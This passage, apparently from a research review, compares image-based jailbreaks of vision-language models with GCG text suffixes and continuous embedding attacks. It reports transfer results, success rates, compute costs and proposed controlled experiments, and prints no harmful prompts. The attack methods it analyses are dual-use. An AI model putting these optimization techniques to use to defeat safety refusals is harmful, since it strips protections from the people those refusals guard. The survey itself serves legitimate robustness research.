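HarmBench tested image and suffix attacks on different requests, so its results don't compare them directly. The benchmark has separate sets of 400 text requests and 110 requests that refer to a picture, and it ran GCG on text-only models and PGD on multimodal ones. The task also differed for the image attack, since a request about a picture makes sense only if the picture stays recognizable. HarmBench is fairer in one respect, because it standardized the judge and the length of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues had found that answer length alone could change success rates by up to 30% under older judges that search for refusal phrases.

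### Universal images on more than 40 models

Some of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimized on open models also worked on closed ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would transfer in the same way among more than 40 open VLMs.

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could check whether transfer depended on any of these. They optimized each image to make harmful answers to many requests more likely, then had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers to new requests were.

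In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, the image always jailbroke the model it was made for, in fewer than 500 steps. It took about as long on models with safety training as on models without. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

The researchers then optimized single images against eight VLMs at once. Each image jailbroke all eight, and optimizing it took about as many steps as optimizing an image against one model. These images also failed to jailbreak any model outside the group.

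Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer only between nearly identical models:

- **More training data.** They attacked one VLM and tested the image on three others that started from the same weights but saw additional training data. Claude's harmfulness score on those three rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
- **Longer training.** An image made for a VLM after one pass over its training data lost most of its effect as training went on. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not much above the 30% without an attack.
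- **Different training stages.** Some VLMs, like LLaVA, start by training only the connector between vision encoder and language model, while others train the language model with it from the start. Images did not transfer from a VLM trained in one stage to one trained in two, although both began with the same weights.

Images optimized against eight VLMs that closely resembled the target worked almost as well as images optimized against the target itself, except when the target was trained in two stages. An attacker would rarely have eight models this similar to a closed model.

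The contrast with text is less sharp than it looks. Zou and colleagues used different models and judges, and for their best transfer results they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy that Schaeffer and colleagues also cite, disputes how well suffixes transfer.

### Transfer from Chameleon

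Rando and colleagues tested whether the universal images and suffixes they had made on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon transferred to the 30-billion-parameter version and to LLaVA-1.6 with a Llama 3 language model.

| Attack | Training requests | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, either shortcut | 1, 10 or 20 | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 1 | 2.5% | 21.3% |
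| GCG | 10 | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GCG | 20 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the best GCG suffix raised the success rate by 32.5 points, while the images raised it by 1.2 points, or one request out of 80. But the GCG result depends heavily on the choice of suffix. The suffix trained on 20 requests did slightly worse than no attack, so the 32.5-point gain is a best case that one can't expect from every suffix.

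Some of the images may have failed on Chameleon-30B for reasons largely unrelated to transfer. Images made with the embedding shortcut had already failed on the smaller model with its real tokenizer, so they could not have worked on the larger model if it used its own tokenizer. The 1-hot images are a better test of transfer, because many of those made for single requests still worked on the smaller model after real tokenization. None of them worked on the larger model.

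### One hundred images per request

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found more transfer for images. They optimized images on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 32/255, using ordinary PGD and their own variant, FORCE, meant to transfer better. They made the GCG suffixes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a text-only model. All results below are for the 100 requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. An answer counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase and the HarmBench judge classified it as harmful.

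| Target VLM | GCG | PGD, up to 100 images | FORCE, up to 100 images | PGD, one image | FORCE, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 74% | 61% | 69% | 26% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 53% | 84% | 92% | 53% | 55% |
| Idefics3-8B-Llama3 | 34% | 53% | 64% | 36% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 13% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 5% | 11% | 1% | 4% |

Lin and colleagues compare GCG with sets of up to 100 images, counting a request as a success if any image works. Images lead clearly on InstructBLIP and Idefics3, GCG leads on LLaVA-1.6 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and neither does well on Qwen2.5-VL. But they don't state how many suffixes they tried per request. If it was only one, the fair comparison is with the single-image results. With one image, the images' lead on InstructBLIP almost disappears, their lead on Idefics3 shrinks to between 2 and 8 points,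 and GCG's lead on LLaVA-1.6 grows to 48 points.

The choice of source models may also have affected the ranking. GCG did best on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, whose language model belongs to the same family as the one used to make the suffixes. The images did best on InstructBLIP, which, like LLaVA-1.5, contains a Vicuna model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared language model didn't help images transfer, so this explanation is more plausible for GCG than for the images.

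Some of the successes may not be due to transfer. Lin and colleagues report no success rates for ordinary images. In tests by Zhao, Zheng and Ma, InstructBLIP complied with 24% of AdvBench requests without any attack, so trying 100 ordinary images might also have produced a fair number of harmful answers.

The near-total failure on Llama 3.2 Vision is easier to interpret, because even 100 tries per request achieved almost nothing. It doesn't show that the model resists image attacks in general, since PGD worked well against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a fine-tuned version of the same model, when the attacker had the weights. Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL both connect a separate vision encoder to a language model, so their low rates can't be due to a single tokenizer handling both images and text, as Lin and colleagues claim. The cause is perhaps how the models connect the two parts, or better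 safety training.

Published transfer rates for suffixes vary widely too. According to Papernotes, GCG suffixes made on MiniGPT-4 worked on 39% of requests to a Qwen2.5-VL model, compared with 5% in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different requests, judges and source models.

### Commercial models

Lin and colleagues used up to 100 images per request and got harmful answers to 1% or 2% of MaliciousInstruct requests from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and to 10% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these low rates may overstate the attack's success, because one of the successes they print is a Claude answer about pest control that recommends licensed professionals and suggests alternatives to poison.

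Researchers have reported much higher success rates for attacks that also change the text. Zhao, Zheng and Ma combined an image with a rewritten request and a suffix, which raised the success rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash on MM-SafetyBench from about 1% to 50–57%. The rewritten request alone achieved over 40%, so the image can't account for most of the gain.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, report a 52.8% success rate on commercial models, again for a combination of methods. They optimized their images against a vision encoder alone and found that the images transferred broadly. Schaeffer and colleagues, in contrast, found that a shared vision encoder made no difference to transfer, but they optimized their images on complete VLMs, so those images may have depended more on the rest of the model.

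Another possible exception is UltraBreak, which Promptfoo's *UltraBreak Universal VLM Jailbreak* (2026) lists as a universal and transferable attack. The entry lists nine models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL. Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of such results and said that a different optimization method might have changed their findings.

### Whether images have too much freedom

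Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images transfer poorly because the attacker has too many degrees of freedom. An image can vary in many more ways than a short suffix, so PGD may find one that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model and has no effect on others. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one, since even eight models would hardly restrict the search.

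The number of possible inputs can't fully explain why these images transfer poorly, because images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and the attacker has just as much freedom there. A larger search space may also contain more images that work on many models. If so, the difficulty is that PGD does not favor those images over ones that work on a single model.

The failed transfer between one-stage and two-stage VLMs is also hard to explain by the attacker's freedom to change pixels alone, because the attacker could change the same pixels in both cases. The models differed in how their connectors had been trained by the time the language model began to change. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. Each connector may learn its own way of turning pictures into embeddings, so an image tuned precisely to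 one may have little effect through another. Suffixes don't pass through a connector, and language models learn their tokens from largely similar text, which could help suffixes transfer more easily.

Lin and colleagues found that changing LLaVA-1.5's weights by only 0.0002 was enough to make an attack image fail, which shows how precisely an image can be tuned. As the search continued, the images relied more and more on fine pixel patterns that carry little meaning. FORCE discourages this reliance, and it raised the success rate on Idefics3 from 53% to 64%, which gives some support to the idea that restricting the search helps.

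On Llama 3.2 Vision, however, the same restrictions raised the rate only from 1% to 2%. The restrictions may have been too mild, since every pixel could still move by 32/255, or the connector may matter more in this model. A more direct test would vary how much the attacker can change within one medium and measure how well the attacks transfer. It could compare small image patches with full images, or 20-token suffixes with suffixes of several hundred tokens.

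## Attacks on activations: why images are easier to optimize

Pixels differ from text tokens in three ways, and each could explain why image attacks need less compute and sometimes succeed more often:

- Pixels are continuous, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.
- An image has far more values to adjust than a suffix of 20 or 32 tokens.
- A vision module can produce embeddings that match no word, so the language model may receive inputs unlike any it saw in training.

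A rival explanation is that training a model to use images weakens its refusals.

An image attack differs from a suffix attack in all three ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Experiments that change a language model's input vectors directly, without an image, come closer to separating their effects.

### Output tokens per adversarial token

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked the vectors that a language model's embedding layer passes to the rest of the network. Fort fed the model a string of random tokens and ran a gradient optimizer for 300 steps to find numbers to add to the vectors of the first *a* tokens. The added numbers could take any value. The attack succeeded if the model wrote a second random string, *t* tokens long, exactly.

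For each a, Fort estimated the target length t_max at which the success rate fell to 50%. It grew in proportion to a:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker controls per adversarial token. Fort also let the attacker change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or required one perturbation to produce n different targets after n different contexts. The results fit

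t_max = κ · f · a / n.

On Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, κ was about 128. An attacker who controlled half the numbers in one vector and had to produce two targets could therefore dictate about 128 × 0.5 / 2 = 32 tokens in each target.

To compare vectors with tokens, Fort converted both to bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker dp bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size V carries log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed per output bit is then

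χ = dp / (κ · log₂V).

For Pythia-70M, one vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 output tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so χ is 21.7.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
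| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

One vector can thus determine over 100 tokens on the two largest Pythia models. Fort calls χ surprisingly constant, which is fair for Pythia, but across all eight models it varies by a factor of three. Three of the models have vectors of the same size but very different κ, so κ depends on more than the number of adjustable values.

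Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found similar limits in a study of text compression, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They optimized one input vector until a frozen model could reproduce a given text with at least 99% of tokens correct. For random words, the limit was 72 tokens on Pythia-410M and 139 on Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's figures despite the different success criterion. On Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was 792 tokens for random words and 1,568 for ordinary prose. Llama-3.2-1B's limit for random words was 316 tokens, more than twice that of Pythia-1.4B, although both models use vectors of the same size.

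The attack also works when the altered vector is far from the target. On Pythia-70M, Fort put random tokens between the two, and up to 100 of them made no visible difference. With 2,000, the vector still controlled about eight output tokens. This may help explain why images work well when placed before the request, where ARCA's text attack nearly always failed.

### The same measure for tokens

Fort ran a text attack only on Pythia-70M. The attack replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context one at a time, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best one. Forcing one output token took about 12 adversarial tokens, and forcing four took about 33.

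| Pythia-70M | Token attack | Activation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits per adversarial token | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens per adversarial token | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Output bits per input bit | 0.12 | 0.046 |

The activation attack was about 200 times as powerful per adversarial token, but it had about 525 times as many bits to work with, so each bit of a vector gave less than half as much control as each bit of a token. If continuity itself made an input more powerful, each bit of a vector should have given more control. Fort suggests that it gave less because the model was trained to respond to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors.

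However, the comparison per bit counts all 16 bits of every number, and Fort acknowledged that the model may not use them all. If it effectively used only about six, the two attacks would be equally efficient. Fort also used a simple token search, and a better one would have made tokens look even more efficient.

Fort's experiments within the activation attack provide the stronger evidence that the number of values matters. When the attacker could change only part of a vector, the attack was still continuous and could still produce vectors that match no token, but the attacker's control shrank in proportion to the number of values they could change.

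Fort's measure leaves out the compute each search needs, and continuity helps most by reducing it. Trying the whole vocabulary at 33 positions takes about 1.7 million forward passes, and that search forced only four tokens. The activation attack's 300 steps take about as much compute as 900 forward passes. Similarly, PGD on relaxed tokens, which searches continuously but ends with real tokens, matched GCG's average success with much less compute.

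### What exact control says about refusals

None of Fort's models had been trained to refuse, and the targets were random strings. A jailbreak requires much less control over the output, because the attacker doesn't need to dictate the whole answer.

Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit on what a vector can encode depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model, not on its length. Suppose an aligned model gives a compliant opening a probability of one in a billion. Making that opening nearly certain takes about 30 bits of control. At the token attack's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, the attacker needs about 250 bits of input, or 17 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

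By this estimate, a 20-token suffix has just enough capacity for a jailbreak, while an image has far more than it needs. That would fit the results on LLaVA, where GCG was nearly as successful as images at jailbreaking but much less successful at producing exact outputs for many prompts.

The estimate is very rough because Fort's rate comes from one tiny model and random text. At that rate, forcing a model to write a 16-token string would take over 130 adversarial tokens. But GCG used only 20 to make Vicuna write most of AdvBench's harmful strings, which average about 16 tokens. Those strings are easier to force because they are ordinary language, and GCG is a better search method than Fort's.

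### Counting possible inputs

Qi and colleagues used a similar counting argument to explain why text is harder to attack. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 color values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^150,528, or about 10^362,507, different images. Such an image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, and filling those positions with words from a 10,000-word dictionary allows only 10,000^32, or 10^128, different texts.

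But this count includes many inputs that have the same effect. Two images that differ by one level in one pixel count separately, although the model will almost certainly answer both the same way. The vision encoder also compresses the image. MiniGPT-4 reduces the 150,528 color values to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each before a linear layer expands them to the size Vicuna expects. Many different images must therefore produce nearly the same embeddings.

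The attacker also has fewer options than the number of bits in the embeddings implies. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens. With random words, they got 316 tokens from Llama-3.2-1B, about a sixth of that.

The number of possible inputs can be a misleading guide to an attack's success, as results on LLaVA show. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, each color value can take at most three levels, which still allows about 10^71,820 images. The best image Bailey and colleagues found within that budget jailbroke the model on 10% of requests. Their GCG suffix succeeded on 82%, although there were only about 10^144 possible suffixes.

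### Continuous attacks on aligned text models

An attacker who has the weights can skip the vision module and optimize input vectors directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues did this to an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), using the sign of the gradient as PGD does but with no limit on the changes. The model produced the target opening for every AdvBench request after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. This takes about as much compute as 26 forward passes, roughly a ten-thousandth of a standard GCG run. The model had no vision training, so such training could not have weakened its refusals.

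Some of the answers then got stuck repeating a phrase. A larger study, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), added 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after the request and checked the answers for refusal phrases. The universal attacks in the table used a quarter of AdvBench for training and the rest for testing.

| Model | Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
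| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Direct, first compliant opening | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Direct, any checked step | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Universal, unseen requests | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Direct, first compliant opening | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Direct, any checked step | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Universal, unseen requests | 83.8% | 85.9% | 85.1% |

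The 100% success rate on Llama-2 counts a request as a success if any of about 20 answers, taken at different steps of the search, contains no refusal phrase. The 68.5% is closer to the success rate of a single try, and is only modestly above the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG. Schwinn and colleagues also describe generating answers after the target opening, so the attack may not have had to make the model write that opening itself.

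Using 20 times as many values helped the direct attack on Llama-2 but made no real difference on Vicuna, and it made the universal attack on Llama-2 worse. Schwinn and colleagues found that later steps of the universal search often did worse than earlier ones, which suggests overfitting. One vector of 4,096 numbers seems to be enough for most jailbreaks, so an attacker may not need the extra values in an image.

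Later results were less consistent. In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025), an embedding attack used as a baseline took 1.19 minutes on average, but its success rate ranged from 42% to 89% across models.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with two continuous attacks on the same four text models. The method from *Soft Prompt Threats* adds free vectors after the request, while the paper's own method changes the vectors of the request itself. The tests used the 520 AdvBench requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful.

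| Model | GCG | Added vectors | Changed request vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

Added vectors beat GCG on three of the four models, by 10 to 17 points. The results depend heavily on how answers are judged. On Llama-3.2, 82.7% of the answers obtained with added vectors contained no refusal phrase, but the two judges rated only 18.1% of all answers harmful.

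Li and colleagues suggest that their method does better partly because it has more values to adjust. That may be true, but it also got up to four attempts per request, each with a different target. After the first attempt, it did worse than the added vectors on three of the four models, as measured by refusal phrases. The later attempts could therefore account for much of its lead.

In their experiment, rounding each altered vector to the nearest token gave back the original request exactly, so the attack's whole effect came from small differences that no text can express. But images converted to text kept part of their effect on Llama-2, so the importance of such differences seems to depend on the attack.

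### How few values a jailbreak needs

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, cite Fort and vary the share of each vector that the attacker can change, this time on aligned models. Their attack adjusts the harmful request's vectors over 500 steps. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded 95.3% of the time when it could change all 3,584 numbers in each vector. When it could change only 112 of them, or 1/32, it succeeded more than 49% of the time.

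Fort's law predicts that using 1/32 of the values reduces exact control of the output to 1/32. But jailbreak success fell by less than half, which fits the idea that overcoming a refusal takes relatively few bits.

Easley and Farquhar also ran PEZ, a gradient attack that rounds its embeddings to real tokens. Even with 60 tokens, 5,000 steps and ten tries per request, it succeeded only 57.1% of the time. Following a gradient is apparently not enough when the model receives only real tokens. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of that restriction alone, because PEZ added tokens around the request instead of changing it, and people judged its answers while Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the others.

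### Weaker refusals after vision training

Vision training can considerably weaken a model's refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that this training raised the average attack success rate on text benchmarks from 10.4% to 54.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, even with safe training data. On benchmarks with images, the rate was 96.2%.

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a different problem, which could also affect a frozen backbone. Adding an image shifts the model's internal representations away from those of the text-only inputs on which it learned to refuse. An ordinary picture might therefore weaken refusals even without being optimized. Changing the representations while the model ran restored much of the lost safety without further training.

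Neither problem can explain why embedding attacks succeed on text-only models, and damaged weights can't explain an image's 92% success rate on MiniGPT-4 with a frozen Llama-2. When an image and a suffix target the same VLM, damaged weights should help both attacks.

The shift caused by an ordinary picture is harder to rule out, because it may help only the image attack. But on LLaVA, an ordinary photograph gave only 4% success, compared with 92% for the best images, so most of their success came from optimization.

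### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would use one frozen, aligned language model, with the same requests, target openings, input positions and judges throughout. It would record success at several levels of compute and change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Search the same set of vectors by gradient descent and by swaps between points on a fine grid | Gradient descent needs less compute or succeeds more often |
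| Number of values | Let gradient descent adjust 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 numbers | Success keeps rising with the number |
| Values outside the vocabulary | Run GCG with real tokens, then with equally many made-up ones, each halfway between two real tokens | The made-up tokens work better |
| Damaged weights | Run the same suffix search on the chat model before and after vision training | The search gets easier after training |
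| Shift caused by a picture | Run the suffix search with and without an ordinary picture | The picture makes the search easier |

The made-up vocabulary is the most useful control because it gives the attacker inputs that match no word, but the search is still discrete and has no more choices.

Easley and Farquhar's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of the number of values, but even their weakest attacker controlled far more information than a suffix carries. With 112 numbers per vector, a 20-token request gives the attacker 2,240 numbers. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 300 bits, equivalent to 19 numbers at 16 bits each. If gradient descent on 19 numbers did no better than GCG, the main benefit of continuity would be saving compute. If it still succeeded nearly every time, the number of values could hardly be the main reason that images are easier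 to optimize.
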